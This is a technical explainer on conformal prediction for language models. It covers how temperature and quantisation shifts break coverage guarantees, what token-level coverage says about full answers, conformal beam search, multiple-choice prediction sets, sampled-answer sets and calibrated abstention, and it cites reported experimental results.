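LAC can fail in both directions. When it is calibrated at a low temperature, the model may give the right answers such high probabilities that the cutoff is set at, say, 0.99. At a higher temperature, even the top answer may fall below that cutoff, leaving the set empty. This probably explains the most extreme result in the study. For one model on DBPedia-14, the worst mismatches reduced LAC coverage to 22%, averaged over the four temperatures, and the average set held only 0.22 labels.

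Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantisation can each reduce coverage on their own, but the averages they report don't separate the two. Even when they fixed the temperature of the model in use, they calibrated at all four temperatures, and nine of the eleven mismatched combinations in the table above involve a different temperature. Most of the loss could therefore come from temperature alone. The effect of quantisation on next-token sets is still unknown, but someone who switches to a 4-bit model has no guarantee until they recalibrate.

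### The largest threshold, and what it costs

If the settings may change after calibration, the user can calibrate separately under each combination of settings and keep the largest threshold. A larger threshold only adds tokens, so the set still contains every token it would have contained with the threshold calibrated for the current settings. Coverage is therefore at least 90% under every combination used in calibration, but it is not guaranteed under others.

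The sets are larger than necessary under most settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser measured the increase for LAC on 4-bit models, averaged over the four temperatures. On MMLU-Pro, coverage rose from 90% to 98%, and the average set grew from 7.1 labels to 8.9, which is close to the complete list of options. They also tried a method that estimates the current settings from the model's probabilities before choosing a threshold, but its sets were even larger, at about 9.2 labels.

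Pooling the calibration scores from all the settings takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. Coverage is 90% on average if the settings occur in the same proportions in use as in calibration, but it can be much lower for a single setting. For 4-bit models at a temperature of 0.5, a pooled LAC threshold covered only 68.6% of answers on MMLU-Pro.

Using the largest threshold could make next-token APS sets much larger, because the vocabulary has a long tail. If only the temperature varies, one calibration at the lowest temperature in use is enough, since APS scores are highest there. The results on MMLU-Pro fit this rule. At a temperature of 0.5, the largest of the twelve thresholds gave APS sets of 8.5 labels on average, almost the same as the 8.4 when the calibration and test settings matched.

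### Calibrating again

A user who knows the current settings can avoid this drawback by storing a separate threshold for each combination of settings. A user who saves the logits from calibration can recompute the scores at any temperature without running the model again. For 3,000 contexts and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the logits take up about 1.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

The temperature used to build the prediction sets can differ from the one used to generate text. A program with access to the logits can always build its sets at a temperature of 1, even when it samples at 0.7, so changing the sampling temperature doesn't change the sets.

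A new prompt format, quantisation level or model version changes the logits, so the user has to run the calibration contexts through the model again. Customers of a commercial service may not know when this is necessary, because the provider can change the numerical format to save memory or serve more requests.

A small test on recent text can reveal a large drop in coverage. If coverage was 90%, a result of 73% on 100 new positions from different documents would be clear evidence that the old threshold no longer works. Detecting a drop to 88% would take several thousand positions.

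## What does covering the right token say about an answer?

A token set with 90% coverage contains the next token of an existing text 90% of the time. Covering the right token is the same as covering the right answer only when the whole answer is one token, as in a multiple-choice exam. Most answers are many tokens long, and several next tokens may be equally good.

### One answer, several first tokens

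A reference token is only what a writer happened to put next. It may be false, and other tokens may be just as acceptable, whereas "dog" is a wrong label for a photograph of a cat. Kotla and Kotla's set for "The atomic number of oxygen is" contained "8", "eight" and "the", all of which can begin a correct ending. A set that contains only "eight" still counts as a miss if the text has "8".

If every reference token is acceptable, coverage understates how often the sets contain at least one acceptable token. Someone who needs only one could use smaller sets. They would ask people to mark every acceptable token in each calibration context, and calibrate on the lowest score among them:

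$$s_i = \min_{v \text{ acceptable after } x_i} s(x_i, v)$$

The rank proof applies to these scores too, but the marking takes human labour, whereas ordinary text supplies reference tokens for free.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes a related problem for models that answer a question by picking the most probable of several listed strings. Different wordings of the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, so a wrong answer can score highest. Suppose a model gives "computer", "PC" and "laptop" 0.20 each and "television" 0.25. If the listed options are "computer" and "television", the model picks "television", even though the three words for a computer total 0.60. The paper proposes reweighting each option by how likely it is in that kind of task generally.

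*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the choice if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "computer" has 0.55, "television" has 0.30 and everything else has 0.15, "computer" wins however the 0.15 is divided.

An APS set is less likely than a single choice to miss the right idea. In the first example, a threshold of 0.90 on deterministic scores includes all four words, so the right idea is in the set. But the set appears to contain four competing answers, when the four words express only two.

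A prediction set can also contain the right token when the model would get the full answer wrong, because many different answers can begin with the same token. If a tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, every year from 1000 to 1999 begins with the token "1". A model that can't give the year of a medieval battle can then still produce a one-token set that contains the correct token. In Kotla and Kotla's question-answering test, the reference was only the first token of the answer, so their 89.7% coverage is not a rate of correct answers.

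### One text, several token sequences

Most language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, the encoder starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that were most frequent in a training corpus, always in the same order. The same text therefore always gets the same tokens, called its canonical tokenisation. But other token sequences decode to the same text. "Paris" can be one token, "Par" followed by "is", or five single-letter tokens, and if every fragment is in the vocabulary, there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to split it. The number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the text.

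The model gives some probability to each of these sequences. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) points out that the true probability of a text is the sum over all of them, a sum that is usually impossible to compute. But the reference text always comes in canonical tokens. If its next word is "Paris" and "Paris" is a single token, "Par" counts as wrong even though it could lead to the same text.

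This probably makes little difference near the top of the ranking. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) says that each non-canonical sequence typically has a small probability, though never zero. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical sequence is in practice the most likely one, and that its probability is very close to the text's total probability. Fragments like "Par" could matter more among low-ranked tokens.

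Tokenisation causes a more practical problem when a context ends in the middle of a word. An autocomplete program may have to continue "The capital of France is Par". Calibration contexts taken from finished text end where a canonical token ends, so few of them resemble this one, and the coverage guarantee does not extend to contexts cut mid-word. *Broken Tokens?* found that models remain robust on ordinary tasks when their input is tokenised unusually, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this robustness varies by language. Neither result is about coverage, so it is safest to cut some calibration contexts mid-word as well.

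### What a large set can mean

Suppose a model always answers a question correctly but could begin the answer with any of twenty equally likely tokens. At a threshold of 0.90, APS gives a set of 18 tokens. It gives a set of the same size when the model is asked to name the author of an obscure book and assigns a probability of 0.05 to each of twenty surnames. The first set is large because the answer can be phrased in many ways, and the second because the model is uncertain who the author is. APS can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the probabilities, which are identical.

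A person reading the tokens can often tell the two apart. A program has to generate the answers in full to determine what they mean. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) groups sampled answers by meaning, which removes most differences of wording. The remaining differences can arise because the model lacks the knowledge to answer or because the question is ambiguous. South Africa, for instance, has separate executive, legislative and judicial capitals, so Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein are all correct answers to a question about its capital.

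Azizi's method tries to separate ambiguity in the question from ignorance in the model. The model rewrites each question in five ways and answers each version ten times. Disagreement between versions counts as ambiguity, and disagreement within a version counts as ignorance. The method separates the two poorly, since its ambiguity measure had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.63 for identifying questions that people had labelled ambiguous, where 0.5 is chance. The number of tokens in a set for one position carries less information than fifty complete answers, so it should separate them even less well.

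### When the model continues its own text

Coverage is undefined once the model's own text departs from the reference text, because there is no longer a reference token to check. Checking coverage of the generated token instead would not show whether the answer is good. A token drawn from the model's own distribution follows the model's probabilities exactly, so a randomised APS set with a cutoff of 0.90 contains it 90% of the time, even if the model produces pure nonsense.

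A user could instead ask people to write the next token after each generated passage. This would provide a reference token, but the old threshold might still be wrong because it was calibrated on text written by people, while generated text contains the model's mistakes and recurring patterns. The user would have to recalibrate on generated contexts with human continuations, which an editing tool could collect as people correct drafts.

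Even this becomes circular if the program draws its tokens from the prediction sets, as Ravfogel and colleagues and Ulmer and colleagues did. A new threshold changes which tokens the program can draw, so the later contexts are no longer the kind used to set the threshold.

### Twenty tokens at 90% each

For existing text, the probability that the sets contain every token of a passage can be much lower than the coverage at each position. If each of twenty sets has 90% coverage and misses are independent, all twenty contain their reference tokens with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. Without independence, this probability could be as high as 90%, if all misses fall in the same passages, or as low as zero, since passages average two misses each and every passage could have at least one.

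The union bound states that the chance of any miss is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the misses are dependent. For twenty tokens this sum is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee 90% coverage for the whole passage, the user must set $\alpha$ to 0.1/20 = 0.005 for each token, which requires at least 199 calibration examples.

| Length in tokens | Joint coverage at 90% each, if independent | $\alpha$ per token for 90% jointly | Smallest calibration set |
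|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.02 | 49 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.005 | 199 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.001 | 999 |

Assuming independence would hardly relax the requirement. For twenty tokens, $\alpha$ would be 0.00525 instead of 0.005.

Calibrating on whole passages works better. The user scores every token of a calibration passage and keeps only the highest score. The same rank proof shows that a threshold at the usual rank among these maxima covers all the tokens of a new passage at least 90% of the time. Nine passages are enough for a finite threshold. If the misses cluster, the threshold will tend to be lower than the one from the union bound. With a perfect model and randomised scores, however, the threshold is still $0.9^{1/20} \approx 0.995$, so each set reaches far into the tail.

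Sets that cover a passage in this sense allow too many passages for anyone to read. If each of 20 sets has only four tokens, they allow $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, different passages.

### A threshold at every step of a beam search

Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, build a list of complete sequences instead. They start from beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each by one token and keeps the most probable results. Their dynamic version replaces the fixed number with a calibrated threshold at each step. It scores a partial sequence by its probability under the model, so it is closer to LAC than to APS. Calibration works as follows:

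1. Score the first token of every correct calibration sequence, and set the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the sequences falls below it.
2. Discard those sequences.
3. Score the first two tokens of the remaining sequences, set a second threshold in the same way, and continue to the maximum length $L$.

For a new input, the search keeps every partial sequence that passes the threshold at each step. Whether the correct sequence passes does not depend on what else is in the beam, so coverage is still defined even though the model is generating. Each threshold is set using only sequences that survived the earlier steps, so the final list contains the correct sequence with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^L$, even if the steps are not independent. The 12% for twenty tokens at 90% each is therefore a guaranteed minimum.

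Deutschmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a single correct output. One T5 model, a network that turns one sequence into another, added integers, with results of up to 5 tokens. A second predicted the products of chemical reactions, written as strings of up to 50 tokens.

| Task | Coverage per step | Guaranteed for the sequence | Measured | Average list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
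| Addition | 98% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 4.8 |
| Addition | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Reactions | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
| Reactions | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

Coverage was somewhat above the guaranteed level in every row because many sequences end before the maximum length. For chemistry, an ordinary beam of ten sequences contained the correct product 69.9% of the time, and the dynamic lists nearly matched this with an average of 4.1 sequences. For addition, an ordinary beam of five sequences had higher coverage (96.1%) than the dynamic lists (92.4%), which averaged 4.8 sequences.

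Raising the chemistry target from 60.5% to 77.8% made the average list more than ten times as long, and many lists had over 100 sequences. The method also needs a maximum length set in advance. Its inventors recommend it for prediction tasks with one right answer and consider it less suitable for general language modelling, where a question has many acceptable answers.

They also tried filtering the results of an ordinary beam search with one threshold. The filtered list can never cover more than the beam does, so with ten sequences, its coverage for chemistry could not exceed 69.9%, whatever level the user requested.

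### Must the guarantee weaken with length?

In *COVER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise the factor $(1-\alpha)^L$, which approaches zero for long outputs. They also object that using one threshold per step tends to discard sequences with rare tokens. Their method groups tokens whose scores have similar distributions and gives each group its own threshold at each step. It then adjusts all the thresholds together until at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the calibration sequences pass all of them.

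Their theorem limits the failure rate for the whole sequence to $\alpha$ plus a sum of error terms, one set for each combination of step and group. The terms shrink as the calibration set grows, so coverage approaches $1-\alpha$ at any length. With limited data, longer sequences and extra groups loosen the bound because they add more terms. For example, suppose a sequence has twenty steps with one group each, a 10% failure target is split evenly over the steps, and the bound holds with 90% confidence. The bound on the failure rate is then about 34% with 3,000 calibration sequences and about 15% with 30,000.

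A single threshold on the highest token score is much more precise. With 3,000 independent passages of any length, its true coverage would lie between 88.9% and 91.1% for 95% of calibration sets. The decay that Chen and colleagues criticise can therefore be avoided without their method. Their method would have a real advantage if it treated rare tokens better, but the main text reports no experiments that test this.

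### Letters as class labels

In a multiple-choice exam, one token can be the whole answer. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the program applies softmax to the logits of the letters alone. Each question has one correct letter, the letters can't be paraphrased, and there is no long tail of unlikely tokens. Here, a 90% coverage rate means the prediction set contains the correct answer for 90% of questions, if the answer key is right.

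*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied LAC to LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from the exam collection MMLU. Coverage was close to 90% when calibration and test questions came from the same subject. The sets were largest in hard subjects such as formal logic and smallest in easy ones such as marketing. The model's first choice was right more often when the set was small. When the threshold was calibrated on high school computer science, the sets contained the right answer for only about 83% of business ethics questions.

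APS behaves differently. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* compared it with LAC on five tasks of 10,000 questions each. Every question had six options, two of which, "I don't know" and "None of the above", were never correct. The table gives averages over the five tasks for a 90% coverage target.

| Model | Accuracy | LAC coverage | LAC size | APS coverage | APS size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
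| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 90.7% | 1.64 | 95.2% | 2.70 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 90.5% | 2.07 | 94.4% | 2.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 90.3% | 2.31 | 92.9% | 2.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 90.1% | 3.03 | 90.9% | 3.14 |

APS coverage exceeds the target rate, most of all for the most accurate model, probably because of how the published algorithm handles empty sets. Its deterministic APS scores give an empty set when the model is very confident, and the algorithm then adds the top option. The rank proof gives 90% coverage before this step. At that confidence, the added option is usually right, so the step raises coverage further.

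The effect was extreme for Qwen-14B on a test of common-sense inference, where its first choice was right 91% of the time. LAC sets averaged 1.01 options, while APS sets averaged 3.03 and contained the right answer 99.2% of the time. Deterministic scores close to 1 had again raised the threshold for every question.

The one advantage of APS was in sets with a single option, which for InternLM-7B on MMLU were right 92.7% of the time with APS and only 80.4% with LAC. A user who assumes the stated 90% applies to these sets would therefore trust LAC's too much. But Kumar and colleagues found coverage near 90% even for single-option LAC sets in most subjects, so this weakness varies between models and tests.

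*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses the sets to simplify multiple-choice questions. If the set contains only C and D, the program removes the other options and asks the model again. This can help the model choose, but the second answer can't be right if the set left out the correct option, so with 90% coverage the final accuracy can't exceed about 90%.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they choose a letter. The letter's probability then depends on text the model generated, but the question still has a correct letter, whereas a free continuation has no correct next token. The user can treat the reasoning as part of the scoring procedure and calibrate on the final probabilities. The guarantee holds if every question goes through the same procedure with fresh random draws, both in calibration and in use.

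### Sets of complete answers

For open questions, nobody can score every possible answer, so the usual approach is to sample some and choose among them. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that generates answers one at a time, rejects any that seems poor or too similar to an earlier one, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. Calibration sets the cutoffs for quality, similarity and confidence.

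This method replaces the reference token with an admission function, a test of whether an answer is good enough. For chest X-ray reports, the test compares each finding with those of a radiologist. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration data, that at least a chosen share of new prompts will have at least one acceptable answer in the set. The other answers in the set may all be wrong.

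A coverage guarantee for an answer is only as meaningful as the admission function, the test that decides whether an answer is acceptable. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, warn that loose tests can admit incomplete or misleading answers. For example, a test of sentence similarity might accept "The treaty dates from 1912" when the correct year is 1921.

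### When no sample is acceptable

Unlike a token set, which can always grow to include the whole vocabulary, a set of sampled answers can include only what was sampled. If none of the samples is acceptable, no threshold can produce a set with an acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues allow for this by having their procedure return no valid setting when it can't establish that one meets the target.

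*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* encountered this limit on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With 20 sampled answers per question and a 90% target, coverage ranged from 76.5% for Falcon-7B to 88.9% for Qwen-72B. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which groups sampled answers by meaning and scores them using the model's internal representations, also lists the finite number of samples as a complication.

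In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the limit before choosing a threshold. They count the calibration questions with no acceptable sampled answer. If there are 150 such questions among 1,000, the lowest miss rate the user can promise is about 15%, so a 90% coverage target is out of reach. In their experiments on six datasets, with 20 samples per question, coverage generally met targets within this limit and fell short of stricter ones. More samples lowered the limit, with diminishing returns. Merging near-identical answers made the sets smaller, which again shows how much of their size came from differences in wording.

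The limit also depends on which answers count as acceptable. Li and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference answer, and repeated the tests with 0.5 and 0.6. A lower threshold makes a higher coverage target achievable, even though the answers stay the same.

Azizi applies the APS score to groups of answers with the same meaning instead of to tokens, using each group's share of the 50 samples as its probability. A reference answer that matches no group gets a score of 1. Azizi calls the share of questions with a match "matchability". The experiments tested three models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters on six datasets, with a 90% coverage target. In 16 of the 18 combinations, coverage exactly equaled matchability, so the sets had included every matching group and could not have covered more. For Qwen3-8B, both figures were 81.1% on TriviaQA but only 36.7% on SimpleQA,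 a collection of hard factual questions.

Larger models helped only moderately, with the match rate over all questions rising from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether a match was likely. Coverage was 65% on all questions and 74% on those the classifier selected, but even 74% is well below 90%.

These numbers come from small models and would be higher for the best current ones, but the limit applies to any model that answers from a finite number of samples.

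### Declining to answer

Xu and colleagues avoid the need for an acceptable sample by judging only the answer that the model actually gives. They calibrate a cutoff on an uncertainty score, and the program says "I don't know" above it. The cutoff determines what share of questions the program answers. By Bayes' rule, the accuracy of those answers is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{P(\text{answered} \mid \text{correct}) \cdot P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{answered})}.$$

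Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and the program answers half of them, including 75% of those the model gets right. Its accuracy on answered questions is then 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90%. Xu and colleagues use calibration data to compute a lower bound on the share of the model's correct answers that the program keeps (0.75 here) and an upper bound on the share of questions it answers (0.5 here). They estimate the model's overall accuracy (0.6 here) as the share of calibration answers that are correct, so the resulting bound is approximate. Across six datasets, their method averaged 75.0% accuracy on the questions it answered, the highest of the methods they compared.
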